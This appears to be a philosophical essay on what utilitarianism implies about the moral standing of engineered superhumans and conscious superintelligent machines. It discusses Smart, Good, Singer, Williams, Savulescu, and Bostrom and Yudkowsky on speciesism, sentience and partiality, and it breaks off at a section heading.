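# What a utilitarian owes to engineered superhumans and conscious superintelligent machines

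## Smart's question about superior beings

Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences for how well lives go. J. J. C. Smart defended a strict form of this view in a short monograph, *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (Smart, 1961). He revised it for *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), where it is followed by a critique by Bernard Williams. At the end of the section "Utilitarianism and the future", Smart asks how a utilitarian should regard a being of a higher kind than any human, either an engineered successor to our species or a conscious machine more intelligent than anyone. He calls such a being a "superman"; this report uses "superior being" to avoid the comic-book associations. He discusses the question in only a few paragraphs and leaves it open.

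### The cases

Smart introduces the superior being at the end of an argument about how far ahead a utilitarian has to look. Smart thinks the answer is usually not far, because the remote effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond, or the good and bad ones cancel out. But a statesman contemplating nuclear war must consider even a small chance of destroying the human race, and so effects over perhaps millions of years. People planning flights to other planets must allow for bacteria to which nothing on Earth has immunity. Smart then turns to technologies that would change who exists to be affected.

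The mildest case is "positive eugenics", encouraging people with desirable genes to have children. Smart supposes that it could one day markedly raise the intelligence of the whole human race, and he stipulates that nobody uses tyrannical or unpleasant means and that the species keeps its genetic diversity. These stipulations remove the obvious objections, leaving the question of whether more intelligence is good, and why. Because everyone concerned is still human, a utilitarian who cares only about humans and one who cares about all creatures that can feel have no reason to disagree about it.

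Smart's question about superior beings arises once biological engineering can produce "a higher species of man altogether", because the beneficiaries may then no longer belong to our species. Smart thinks the same issues arise if someone builds a conscious, ultra-intelligent artefact. He supposes one without discussing whether it is possible.

Smart's source for the machine is the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded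 that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good was interested in what the machine could do for people, and his definition does not require it to feel anything. Smart adds consciousness, so things could go well or badly for the machine itself. In an earlier piece, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), Good had considered the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine, since machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. He also wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". The 1962 piece therefore contains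 both of Smart's routes to a superior being. Smart knew the volume it appeared in, since he cites another of Good's contributions to it, but he does not say that he took the pairing from there.

Smart asks what attitude a utilitarian might take towards actions that would lead to the production of a superior being. He describes two people. One values only the happiness of his own species and is indifferent to species above and below it. He might even fear and hate the superior being, and Smart compares his ethics to the ethics of the tribe. The other agrees with John Stuart Mill that the life of a discontented Socrates is better than that of a contented fool. Smart asks whether this second person should "similarly yield ethical precedence to the superman".

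The argument depends on the word "similarly". If a wiser human life ranks above a more contented one, the same ranking seems to place a superior being's life above any human's. Smart does not say whether this inference holds. He ends the section by remarking that the serious disagreements for now concern "inferior beings", over such things as factory farming, and that the power to develop a superior species would make the choice between a morality of one species and a morality of all sentient beings much more of a live issue.

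Smart's two people could be the same person, since he defines one by which beings that person counts and the other by what that person thinks good. Someone might rank Socrates above the fool and still care only about humans. Someone else might count every creature that can feel and value nothing but pleasure. Smart's passage leaves out this second combination, although Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, came close to holding these views. A person who held them would not be impressed by superior intelligence alone and would want to know how much the being enjoys and suffers.

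### The utilitarian's vocabulary

Smart is an act-utilitarian. He holds that an act is right if no available alternative has better total consequences for those whose welfare counts. A being's welfare is how well things go for it, from its own standpoint. Since nobody knows all the consequences of an act, Smart's working rule is to maximize probable benefit. He rejects rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by the consequences of a general rule requiring it. He argues that if the point of a rule is human happiness, keeping it when breaking it would do more good is "rule worship". On his view, then, a rule that humans come first cannot justify favoring humans over a superior being when doing so would make things worse overall.

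An act-utilitarian first judges which total outcome is better, then commends the act that leads to it. Someone can accept the ranking of outcomes without accepting that we should act on it, as when a person admits that breaking a promise would do more good but still thinks it should be kept. With superior beings, both the ranking and the step to action are in doubt, but Smart's puzzle is mainly about the ranking.

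That ranking requires distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good as a means. A visit to the dentist is good only as a means. Intelligence could be good as a means, because it prevents wars and cures diseases, or good in itself, even where it does neither. Utilitarians disagree about which things are good in themselves. Hedonistic utilitarians, such as Bentham, count only pleasure and the absence of pain. Quasi-ideal utilitarians (Smart coined the name for Mill) hold that nothing is good without pleasure, but that the kind of pleasure also affects its value. Ideal utilitarians, such as G. E. Moore, hold that states of mind like knowledge are good in themselves, whether or not they give pleasure.

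They also need to settle whose welfare goes into the total. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A sentientist ethics gives equal weight to equal welfare in any sentient being, whatever its species or material. A species ethics counts only the welfare of one's own species, or gives it more weight because it is one's own. Smart is oddly hesitant between the two. When he states his principle in 1973, he speaks of all human beings "or perhaps all sentient beings", and he repeats the "perhaps" when he describes the sentiment behind the principle and when he gives the full doctrine. A footnote preserves the first edition's bolder wording, which refers to the well-being of humanity "or more accurately, of all sentient beings".

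A decade later, Smart no longer hesitated over whether a superior being would count morally. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* (Smart, 1984), he describes the utilitarian as wanting the greatest happiness of all sentient beings, including any extraterrestrials we might meet, and a note mentions a "superior being from outer space" among those who would fall within our concern. He does not say there whether such a being would take precedence.

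### What an argument between utilitarians can achieve

Smart was a non-cognitivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions and that people who utter them typically express something closer to desire or approval than to belief. Smart took most of his system from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought we can know the ultimate principles of utilitarianism by intellectual intuition. Smart accepts the principles but thinks they express an attitude rather than something known by intuition. This attitude is generalized benevolence, the disposition to seek good consequences for everyone, counting oneself equally with others. He therefore doesn't try to prove utilitarianism. He tries to state it clearly and remove confusions that stand in its way,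 and otherwise relies on "the good feeling of his readers".

People can still argue about ethics, because attitudes can be inconsistent with each other. In Smart's example, someone who says "Boo to snakes" can consistently boo all reptiles but cannot consistently cheer for them. Similarly, someone who favours the happiness of every sentient being, and agrees that a certain machine is sentient, cannot consistently be indifferent to that machine's happiness. But someone who never favoured the happiness of every sentient being can be indifferent to it without inconsistency. Earlier in the section on the future, Smart discusses people whose benevolence is local, either in space, which results in the ethics of a tribe or a race, or in time, which limits their concern to the present generation. He says that he cannot accuse such an opponent of confusion or superstition, only of limited vision.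 He likens a utilitarian who cares only about our species to a member of a tribe, so he would presumably have to say the same of that utilitarian. On Smart's premises, then, no argument could show species ethics to be false.

Argument can reveal whether someone really holds species ethics as an ultimate attitude or holds it because of some further belief. Smart takes an illustration from the writer George Borrow, in which a Quaker wearing a beaver hat reproaches Borrow for fishing for sport. Borrow might have asked whether this was consistent, since beavers presumably suffer more than fish. The Quaker might have answered that God made both animals for our use, and Borrow could then have disputed the factual picture of the universe behind that answer. Or they could have compared the beaver's loss with the discomfort of going without a hat. Such a dispute mixes factual reasoning with rhetoric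 until the two either agree or know exactly where they differ. A dispute about superior beings would probably go the same way. The claim that such a being cannot really feel anything is open to evidence and philosophical argument, but argument may stop when someone accepts that it feels and objects only that it is not one of us.

Through most of his essay, Smart treats such disagreements as tolerable because people with different ultimate aims tend to recommend the same acts. The hedonist and the admirer of higher pleasures will both encourage poetry, the first for its effects and the second for its own sake. This agreement depends on different goods occurring together, as they mostly do in ordinary life, but Smart recognizes that they can occur separately. When he concedes that hedonists and non-hedonists may sometimes recommend different acts, he refers the reader to further "science fiction"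 possibilities on the later pages where the superior being appears.

Some readers may find it repugnant that humans should ever give way to a superior being, and Smart never settled how much such a reaction should count. He had once been inclined to discount reactions of this kind as products of childhood conditioning, and to correct particular feelings by the general principle. By 1973 he was also drawn to the opposite procedure, correcting the general principle by particular feelings. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had described a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. Smart accepted that a consistent utilitarian must approve of the framing, but he was unhappy about it. Someone who thinks that there are moral truths faces the same choice between procedures, except that for them the repugnance may be evidence about what is true.

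### Four questions in one

Smart begins by asking about producing a superior being and ends by asking about yielding precedence to one. His discussion raises at least four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

For a sentientist, a superior being counts morally if it is sentient, and intelligence does not prove that it is. A strict adherent of species ethics would exclude a conscious machine whatever it feels, and might also exclude an engineered superhuman, depending on where the species ends. Smart fairly clearly favoured the sentientist view. In *Metaphysics and morality* (1987), a volume of essays in his honour, he called a humane attitude to animals "a natural corollary of utilitarianism", and the reasoning does not depend on the creature being less intelligent than we are.

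Two beings can both count morally but stand to gain or lose very different amounts from the same event. A superior being might have a larger or smaller capacity for welfare than ours, meaning the range of good and bad that it can undergo in a given time. A utilitarian who gives it more of a scarce resource because it would benefit more would do the same for a human who stood to benefit more, so he is not favouring it for being superior.

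Smart's talk of precedence suggests that a being's superiority gives it extra weight, beyond what is at stake for it. There are two ways to defend this. Its satisfactions might be worth more in themselves than equally pleasant human ones, or it might have a higher moral status, so that its interests count for more than equal human interests. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom call a being with this higher status a "super-patient", and they stress that its interests would get greater consideration because of its status, not because they were stronger. Whether such a being could exist is disputed. Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that most philosophers hold that nothing matters more than a human being. Smart's wording leaves room for either defence, although his appeal to Socrates fits the one based on more valuable satisfactions better.

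Whether anyone should make such a being depends on how its own life would go and what it would do to others. It also depends on whether adding a happy being to the world is an improvement, or whether only the happiness of those who exist anyway matters.

Suppose that engineers can build a conscious machine that outthinks every mathematician but has only faint feelings. An hour's work on a good theorem gives it about as much pleasure as a person gets from a cup of tea, and an idle hour bores it slightly. Electricity runs short, and a hospital needs the machine's supply to treat a patient in severe pain. A hedonistic utilitarian with a sentientist ethics will say that the machine counts but has very little at stake, and that its intelligence doesn't make its boredom matter more, so the patient should get the electricity. The same utilitarian may still strongly favour building the machine, because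 its theorems would benefit millions. A quasi-ideal utilitarian might hold that an hour of great mathematics is worth more than its faint pleasantness suggests, and would then have to decide whether it is worth more than relieving the patient's pain. An adherent of species ethics gives the machine's interests no weight, but may still want it built as a tool.

If the machine instead suffered terribly whenever it was idle, far more than the patient does, the hedonist would have to give it the electricity. The hedonist would also have a strong reason never to build another such machine.

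## Whose welfare counts: one's own species or all sentient beings

Smart compares the utilitarian who cares only about his own species to a member of a tribe. This sounds like a rebuke, but tribal loyalty can range from giving outsiders' welfare no weight to saving a neighbor before a stranger when both are drowning. Species ethics varies in the same way, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

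### How much less an outsider counts

Suppose a single dose of medicine would give a human 10 units of welfare or a superior being 100. The person handing out the medicine gives the human's welfare a weight of 1 and the superior being's welfare a weight of *w*. The weighted benefits are then 10 for the human and 100*w* for the superior being, so the human gets the dose if *w* is below 0.1 and the superior being gets it if *w* is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the weighted benefits are equal.

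An exclusive species ethics sets *w* at 0, so outsiders count for nothing and the human would get the medicine even for a mild itch. A discounting species ethics sets *w* between 0 and 1, so the result depends on how much each being stands to gain. At a weight of 0.5, the superior being's benefit of 100 counts as 50, which is still far more than the human's 10. If the superior being stood to gain 1,000, the human would get the medicine only at weights below 0.01. A large enough gain can overcome any fixed discount, so someone who wants to protect humans in every case has to exclude outsiders altogether. A tie-breaking species ethics gives outsiders full weight and favors humans only when the totals are equal. Here the superior being gets the medicine, and would get it even if its benefit were 10.1 and the human's were 10.

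Any utilitarian can accept loyalty as a tie-breaker. If two acts have equally good consequences, both are right, and people may choose between them out of loyalty or by tossing a coin.

The other two versions are less clearly utilitarian. Smart calls the man who values only his own species' happiness "a kind of utilitarian", and the man does add up welfare, maximize the total and treat every human alike. But the same procedure can be applied to any smaller group. Someone who counts only Belgians also maximizes a total, and so does an egoist, who counts only himself. If egoism is not a form of utilitarianism, then utilitarianism requires more than maximizing a total. The usual candidate for the further requirement is the dictum that Mill attributed to Bentham, that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. By that standard, the exclusive view is utilitarian in how it treats members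 of the species but not in how it treats other sentient beings. The discounter ignores nobody, but at a weight of 0.1 he treats the same pain as ten times worse in one being than in another, which is hard to reconcile with the dictum.

Still, neither commits what Smart called rule worship, since they don't follow a rule when they think breaking it would do more good. They disagree with the sentientist about how much good each act does.

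An ethics that counts only one's own species must also say who belongs to that species. Suppose engineers enhance each generation slightly. Neighboring generations can have children together, but the five-hundredth could not have children with the first. If an adherent of species ethics draws a line at some generation, a mother counts but her nearly identical daughter does not. He might instead count everyone connected to us by an unbroken chain of parents and children. But that chain also runs back to the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and from them to today's chimpanzees, so he would count far more animals than he meant to. He could also give beings less weight the more distant they are from us. This avoids a sharp line, but the weights then depend on who assigns them, because the two-hundred-and-fiftieth generation would put itself at the center and discount us.

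A conscious machine raises no such puzzle, because on a biological reading of "species" it was never a member of ours, even if its mind matches that of the five-hundredth generation. Smart thought that engineered superhumans and conscious machines raise similar issues. They do for a sentientist, but an adherent of species ethics may have to treat the two kinds of being quite differently.

### The case for equal weight

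The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer did more than anyone to make species ethics seem wrong. He popularized the usual word for it, "speciesism", which *Science and Speciesism* dates to the 1970s. In *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, Singer describes a speciesist as someone who favors human beings simply because of their species membership. By this definition, a person who saves a human instead of a mouse because the human has more to lose is not a speciesist, and neither is one who saves a superior being for the same reason.

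The argument for a sentientist ethics starts from what gives a being any claim on us. In a 1789 footnote on animals, Bentham held that the question is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it from its own standpoint, and these interests differ between beings. A chicken, for example, has an interest in avoiding pain but presumably none in hearing the Beatles (Hear This Idea podcast page, *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*).

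The next premise is that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of another. He also thought it arbitrary to exclude the pleasure of any sentient being.

The last premise is that species makes no difference in itself. Two pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad for those who feel them, whether or not the sufferers are human. Singer supports this premise by analogy with racism and sexism, which also discount interests because of group membership. Together the premises rule out the exclusive and discounting versions of species ethics and leave only the tie-breaker.

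Singer's principle is usually applied to creatures with less intelligence than ours, but it also applies to creatures with more. In a passage quoted in Bonnie Steinbock's *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer writes that "the claim to equality does not depend on intelligence", or on moral capacity or strength. If so, a being's superior intelligence does not entitle its headache to extra consideration. Steinbock replied that we treat animals differently because of real differences in ability, not because they have fur. That may be a good defense of our treatment of pigs, but it could also justify beings with greater abilities in giving our interests less weight than their own. It ties moral status to ability instead of species, which leads towards the idea that moral status comes in degrees.

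The premise about species is the most open to challenge. Shelly Kagan, quoted in BioEdge, notes that Singer dismisses the speciesist by insisting that "pain is pain", and asks what the argument for this last step is. He adds that little except intuition supports drawing the moral line at sentience. If sentientists may rely on an intuition, perhaps speciesists may too. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion that someone can be a speciesist without being prejudiced, but with a different argument, because many philosophers found Kagan's deeply unsatisfactory.

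Kagan is right that the sentientist has no proof, but the sentientist and speciesist intuitions are not quite equally strong. Anyone who has had a toothache knows why pain matters to the one who has it, and the reason does not seem to be that the sufferer is human. This may persuade someone who has no settled view, but a person who feels strongly that human pain is worse will reply with another intuition.

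### Material and origin

An adherent of species ethics may argue that a conscious machine should count for less because of what it is made of or because somebody designed it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles that reject these reasons. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

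For the principle about material, they argue that whether a being is made of silicon or carbon has no more fundamental moral significance than skin color. Material can still matter indirectly, because if silicon could not support consciousness, a silicon machine would lack something important. The principle would not apply to that machine, since its experience would differ from ours. For the principle about origin, they appeal to human cases. Few people now think that in vitro fertilization or the deliberate selection of sperm and eggs affects a child's moral status, and even opponents of cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. If the method used to create a fetus left it without a brain, its status would change, but only because the child would have no mind. A child born without a brain through natural causes would have the same status.

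Neither principle requires us to treat everyone alike. Parents have duties to their own child that they do not have to an identical child next door, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that the creators or owners of an artificial mind may likewise have special duties to it.

The principles are of limited use for superior beings because they only compare beings with the same functionality and the same experience. A superior being can by definition do things that no human can, so it has no human equivalent whose moral status it could share. But if we accept the principles, an engineered superhuman and a machine with exactly the same kind of mind have the same moral status. An adherent of species ethics who would welcome his superhuman descendants but exclude the machine would have to give up one of these attitudes.

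Bostrom and Yudkowsky list several questions that their principles leave open. One is whether a being could be intelligent and self-aware without any conscious experience, and what its moral status would be if so. Another is how to count the duration of experience in minds that run at different speeds. Suppose a human and a copy of a human mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain are both in pain. A minute's delay in relieving it means another minute of suffering for the human and nearly 17 hours for the copy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that subjective duration is what counts wherever the duration of an experience has basic moral significance, though they don't argue for this principle. A utilitarian has good reason to accept it, because welfare depends on how much suffering the sufferer experiences, which clock time does not measure.

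Copying raises a more practical difficulty. We think people should be free to decide how many children to have, and that society should provide for children whose parents can't. A digital mind that wanted a large clan could copy itself within minutes, and every copy would share that wish. Society could not keep both norms for long. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that some familiar moral rules depend on facts about human reproduction and that we shouldn't treat them as fundamental. An act-utilitarian like Smart would agree, since he never thought such rules were fundamental.

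### Williams and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams, who wrote the critique of Smart in their joint book, gives the best-known defense of favoring humans as such in *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He begins with the idea that humans have a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance admirers of mankind thought humans very important. Luther thought them wretchedly fallen, but he also thought that their fall mattered absolutely. Others look at the size of the universe and conclude that we hardly matter at all. According to Williams, all of them assume that there is a cosmic point of view from which to measure our importance. If there isn't, human life can't be judged important or unimportant in that way. He thinks there is only our own point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal.

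Williams uses this to answer the charge that we overrate ourselves. We can favor humans because they are, unsurprisingly, more important *to us*, without claiming that they are more important in any absolute sense.

Williams argues that "it's a human being" already works as a reason, so favoring humans is not the unreasoned preference that a critic may call a prejudice. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what else is true of them. He also thinks the comparison with racism and sexism fails. Racists and sexists rarely thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a sufficient reason. They either discriminated without justifying it or, when challenged, made up claims about inferior intellect or character. People who favor humans do so openly and do not usually rely on a further justification. Williams adds that one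 would be hard to give. Humans have language and a cumulative culture, but it is unclear why this should settle which animals we may eat. If someone says it is simply better that creatures with culture should flourish, Williams thinks they are appealing to the cosmic point of view again.

He asks the same question of Singer, who wants to judge how wrong it is to kill something by properties such as self-awareness and rationality, not by whether it is human. Why should these properties matter morally if being human doesn't? We do value them, but we value human beings too. If the answer is that the world is simply better for containing these properties, he argues, then we are imagining that our own abilities "are being cheered on by the universe."

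Williams recognizes that this is not Singer's view. Singer is a utilitarian, for whom suffering is what ultimately matters, so Williams also attacks a model that utilitarians have used to explain why all suffering should matter equally. In this model, an ideal observer knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it on impartially, and our narrower sympathies are a bias to correct. Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet. He thinks we can and should extend our sympathies to animals, but he regards doing so as an extension of human life and not an escape from it.

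Williams also considers intelligent visitors from space, who, unlike animals, could argue with us about how we treat them. A human who thought that the only question was how *we* should treat *them* would have badly misjudged the situation. Visitors who come to kill us pose no ethical difficulty, as we would defend ourselves. In Williams's harder case, the visitors are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have much more experience than we do in running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much cultural independence leads to instability. So they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humanity to split into collaborators and resisters, and remarks that "It looks as though the Utilitarians will join the collaborators."

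The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams compares them to a people defending its culture against assimilation, such as the Basques. He thinks we already have this loyalty but never need to spell it out, because no other species can dispute it. In a harsher version of the case, the visitors conclude after careful study that our prejudices are incurable and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Someone who has promised to transcend every human bias would struggle to explain why his reluctance to go is not another one. Williams writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

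Williams thus accepts Smart's comparison with the tribe but denies that it is a serious objection. He doesn't favor counting only our own species' welfare, since he thinks critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. But he doesn't say how much humans should count relative to others, or offer a rival formula for adding up welfare. He doubts that a ranking of outcomes from no particular point of view could tell us what to do, even if we had one.

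### What the critics answered

Singer replied to Williams in 2009, and Julian Savulescu criticized Williams's essay at length in *What Do We Owe the Gods?*, a paper about our duties to radically enhanced beings. Grau quotes both in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) and defends Williams against them.

Savulescu objects that the difference between the human prejudice and racism is an accident of history. A racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason and offer no further justification, and humanists could offer bad justifications, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and that Williams himself conceded that the difference does not prove the human prejudice innocent. This answer corrects a misreading of Williams, but it also grants much of Savulescu's objection. If racism without a justification would be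 no better than the familiar kind, the lack of a justification can't be what makes favoring humans acceptable.

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us have always been silicon-based. We would probably not be much bothered, which suggests to him that species never mattered. Grau concludes instead that we care about the everyday concept of a human being, which is older than genetics and has values built into it. The silicon neighbors would fall under that concept because they have lived among us as people, regardless of what they are made of.

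Grau's reply is good, but it changes what species ethics implies about superior beings. If the everyday concept can include silicon neighbors, it might also include engineered descendants who grow up in human families, and conceivably a machine that had shared a human life. Someone who relies on this concept can't call superior beings outsiders before seeing how they and we live together.

In a further objection, Savulescu changes the burning building example so that the people inside are permanently unconscious, and most of our urgency disappears. He concludes that we were moved by the thought of persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness. Grau replies that if our practices are evidence, we should look at all of them. He borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, although they have no capacities left. Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, asks whether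 such practices are reason to doubt the view that only an individual's own properties matter, or whether we should doubt the practices instead. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) favors doubting the practices and argues that neither belonging to the human species nor sharing a human form of life is enough to give someone a higher moral status than any animal.

For a utilitarian, Savulescu's example suggests only that consciousness matters in a rescue, which a sentientist already believes. It doesn't show that being human carries no extra moral weight when both candidates for rescue are conscious.

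Singer and Savulescu both object that Williams's argument about the ideal observer refutes only negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering and ignore happiness. An observer who also took on the world's joys might want the planet to continue. Grau replies that no sane and decent person could take on so much suffering and find the joys sufficient consolation. He compares this to Ivan Karamazov's question of whether anyone would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

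The critics have the stronger argument here, because what an observer could bear to feel depends on the observer and is little evidence of whether the total is good or bad. A doctor in an emergency room doesn't need to feel every patient's pain to decide who should go first. Moreover, Smart bases his theory on generalized benevolence, which people can have without going insane, rather than on such an observer.

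Singer finds it highly implausible that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge could see no alternative to removing us, but he argues that if that were so, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu suggests that self-interest could rationally justify resistance even if morality demanded surrender, and he allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line." Grau objects that Savulescu's appeal to self-interest changes the subject, since Williams asked whether a universal morality could justify the resisters.

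Williams is also too quick to claim the utilitarians' support. People managed by benevolent strangers would lose languages, ceremonies and projects they care about, and many would be miserable. A sentientist counts all these losses to human welfare at full weight. He would also want to know how anyone could be sure the visitors were as wise as they said, since conquerors often call themselves benevolent. He will collaborate only if the gains exceed the losses and he has good evidence that they do. If both conditions are met, he has no further ground for refusing, and Williams disagrees with him about this.

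Other defenders think the critics have misunderstood the kind of argument Williams was making. *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond, 2018) says that Singer and McMahan, among others, misread the essay, and connects it to his wider criticism of moral theory. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) defends the essay against Savulescu and tries to explain why advocates of genetic enhancement find such views so misguided. If Williams was rejecting the demand for a theory, then objecting that he lacks a good one does not refute him. But this defense also makes him less useful to a utilitarian who wants to know how to weight the welfare of different beings.

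### Partiality without prejudice

Savulescu later helped work out a milder position. In 2016 he, Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane published two papers, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* and *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, on whether we may favor humanity in something like the way we favor our families. They start from G. A. Cohen's view that we have a special reason to preserve human beings, namely "that they are us".

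Pugh and colleagues describe two more burning buildings. In one, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, and they think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the other, both are persons, and it seems permissible to save the human. Species is then a tie-breaker, but a stronger one than the utilitarian tie-breaker, because the tie is between two persons rather than two amounts of welfare. It might therefore favor saving the human even if the extraterrestrial had somewhat more to lose.

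To distinguish favoring humans from racism, Pugh and his coauthors need to show that the relationship between humans is valuable in a way that the relationship between members of a race is not. They draw on Thomas Hurka's defense of favoring one's compatriots, which rests on a shared history and the good it has produced. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades, but it gives him no reason to favor them because it is an evil one. Humanity's history includes crimes, but also science, art and a great deal of welfare. Pugh and his coauthors also claim that only humans have shared in the history through which we developed the capacities that separate us from other animals.

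McMahan doubts that the relationship between members of a species has the kind of value that justifies partiality, and says that it could justify at most doing "marginally more" for our own. The paper on *Bio-Conservatism* allows more partiality in one case. If we had to choose between saving humanity and saving an alien civilization of greater objective value, we might permissibly save humanity, "at least up to a point".

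An act-utilitarian can't accept that last permission as it stands, because he thinks we should bring about the better outcome. But he can accept a good deal of partiality when its effects are good. The paper cites John Cottingham's suggestion that people find it hard to flourish without attachments wider than family and friends, and a world in which humans cared for each other no more than for strangers from another galaxy might be worse. This argument holds only while the attachment does more good than harm. It would also justify racial partiality in any society where that helped people to flourish, an objection Pugh and his coauthors make to Cottingham's account.

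A shared history, like the everyday concept of a human being, may not exclude the superior beings Smart had in mind. Superhumans whom we bred step by step would share our whole past. A conscious machine would not share our biological history, but if it had grown up with human books and company, it would have some claim to our cultural history. Visitors from another planet would share neither our biological nor our cultural history.

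### Visitors who think as we do

So far humans have been the ones favoring their own species. Robert Nozick asked what would follow if we met visitors as much smarter than us as we are than the animals we eat. As Williams reports the argument, if we claim the right to eat less intelligent creatures, we must concede the visitors' right to eat us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) discusses a similar story as a classical argument against animal research. In that story, our greatest cities are like ant mounds to the visitors, and our artistic masterpieces are as dull as a blank wall.

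Whether we must concede anything to more intelligent visitors depends on why we thought we could eat animals. If our reason was that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent, we have to accept that the visitors may use us. If it was that every creature may favor its own kind, the visitors may favor theirs too, though we may fight them. We can keep the privilege for ourselves only by claiming that humans are special from every point of view, including the visitors', and Williams dismissed that kind of absolute importance as an illusion.

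The three strengths of species ethics differ in what they permit the visitors to do. Suppose a visitor would gain 20 units of welfare from eating a human, who would lose 100. If the visitors have an exclusive species ethic, the human's loss counts for nothing and the visitor may eat him. If they weight human welfare at 0.1, the loss counts as 10, so the visitor may still eat him. A human who gives animal welfare the same weight could not object to this in principle. If the visitors use species only to break ties, or not at all, the loss of 100 outweighs the gain of 20 and the visitor may not eat him.

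Williams thought Nozick's argument was at most an objection to one defense of eating meat, not an argument for vegetarianism. He doubted that it succeeded even as an objection, because the meat-eater may care about the animals' absolute level of understanding rather than the gap between theirs and ours. On that view, cows fall below a threshold and we are above it, however clever the visitors are. If the visitors did propose to eat us, Williams thought it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quoted the egoist Max Stirner, who said that the tiger who attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

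The meat-eater can answer Nozick with a threshold, but he is then appealing to a level of understanding instead of species loyalty. A conscious machine could also reach that level, and some humans don't. He must also explain why the threshold lies just below us, since the visitors may have a higher one that seems equally obvious to them and that we fail to reach. Williams's remark about the tiger is sound advice for anyone under attack, but it doesn't help us persuade the visitors or decide what we would want them to believe.

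If we could influence the attitudes of a superior being, as people who engineer one presumably could, we would have a strong reason to want it to be a sentientist and not loyal to its own kind. That reason is self-interested, so it doesn't show that sentientism is correct. Sentientism also would not make us safe. If the being gained 200 units of welfare from eating us, rather than 20, a sentientist utilitarian would have to weigh that gain against our loss of 100. This is close to the worry behind Nozick's "utility monster".

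### If the disagreement is one of attitude

On Smart's non-cognitivist view, the species loyalist need not have made a mistake. Singer takes a different view of such disputes in Walker's interview *Peter Singer*, where he discusses the division between philosophers who believe in objective reasons for action, such as Kant, Sidgwick and Derek Parfit, and followers of David Hume. If there are objective reasons, either the sentientist or the species loyalist may have missed something, even if both are consistent. Grau suspects that the dispute comes down to a clash of sensibilities and will never be fully resolved, but he notes that people who trust moral theory will probably not accept that diagnosis.

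Smart is closer to Williams here than their positions on the visitors suggest. Like Williams, he has given up the idea that the universe endorses his principles, so Williams's attack on the cosmic point of view damages Sidgwick's position seriously and Smart's much less. But when Smart accuses someone with a narrower benevolence of limited vision, he is only inviting that person to look further, and the person may do so and remain unmoved.

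Still, many people who say they care only about humans have probably not examined whether they do. Smart's discussion of future generations suggests a test. He asks those who would ignore future people because their existence is only probable whether they would bomb an island without considering that it probably has inhabitants. We can similarly ask someone who claims to care only about humans whether he would torment a machine that is probably sentient. If he hesitates, he cares about more than his species, and the remaining question is how much. If he doesn't, we can ask whether he would mind superior beings treating him the same way, and whether he would be as indifferent to his own great-grandchildren if they were no longer human. He may remain indifferent without contradicting himself, but many people would find that difficult in the case of a great-grandchild.

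## Consciousness and the capacity for welfare

Someone who would not torment a machine that is probably sentient has accepted that the machine may matter morally. They still have to decide how much weight to give the probability that it is sentient, and how much it could enjoy or suffer if it is, and the machine's intelligence does not determine either.

### Minds that feel nothing

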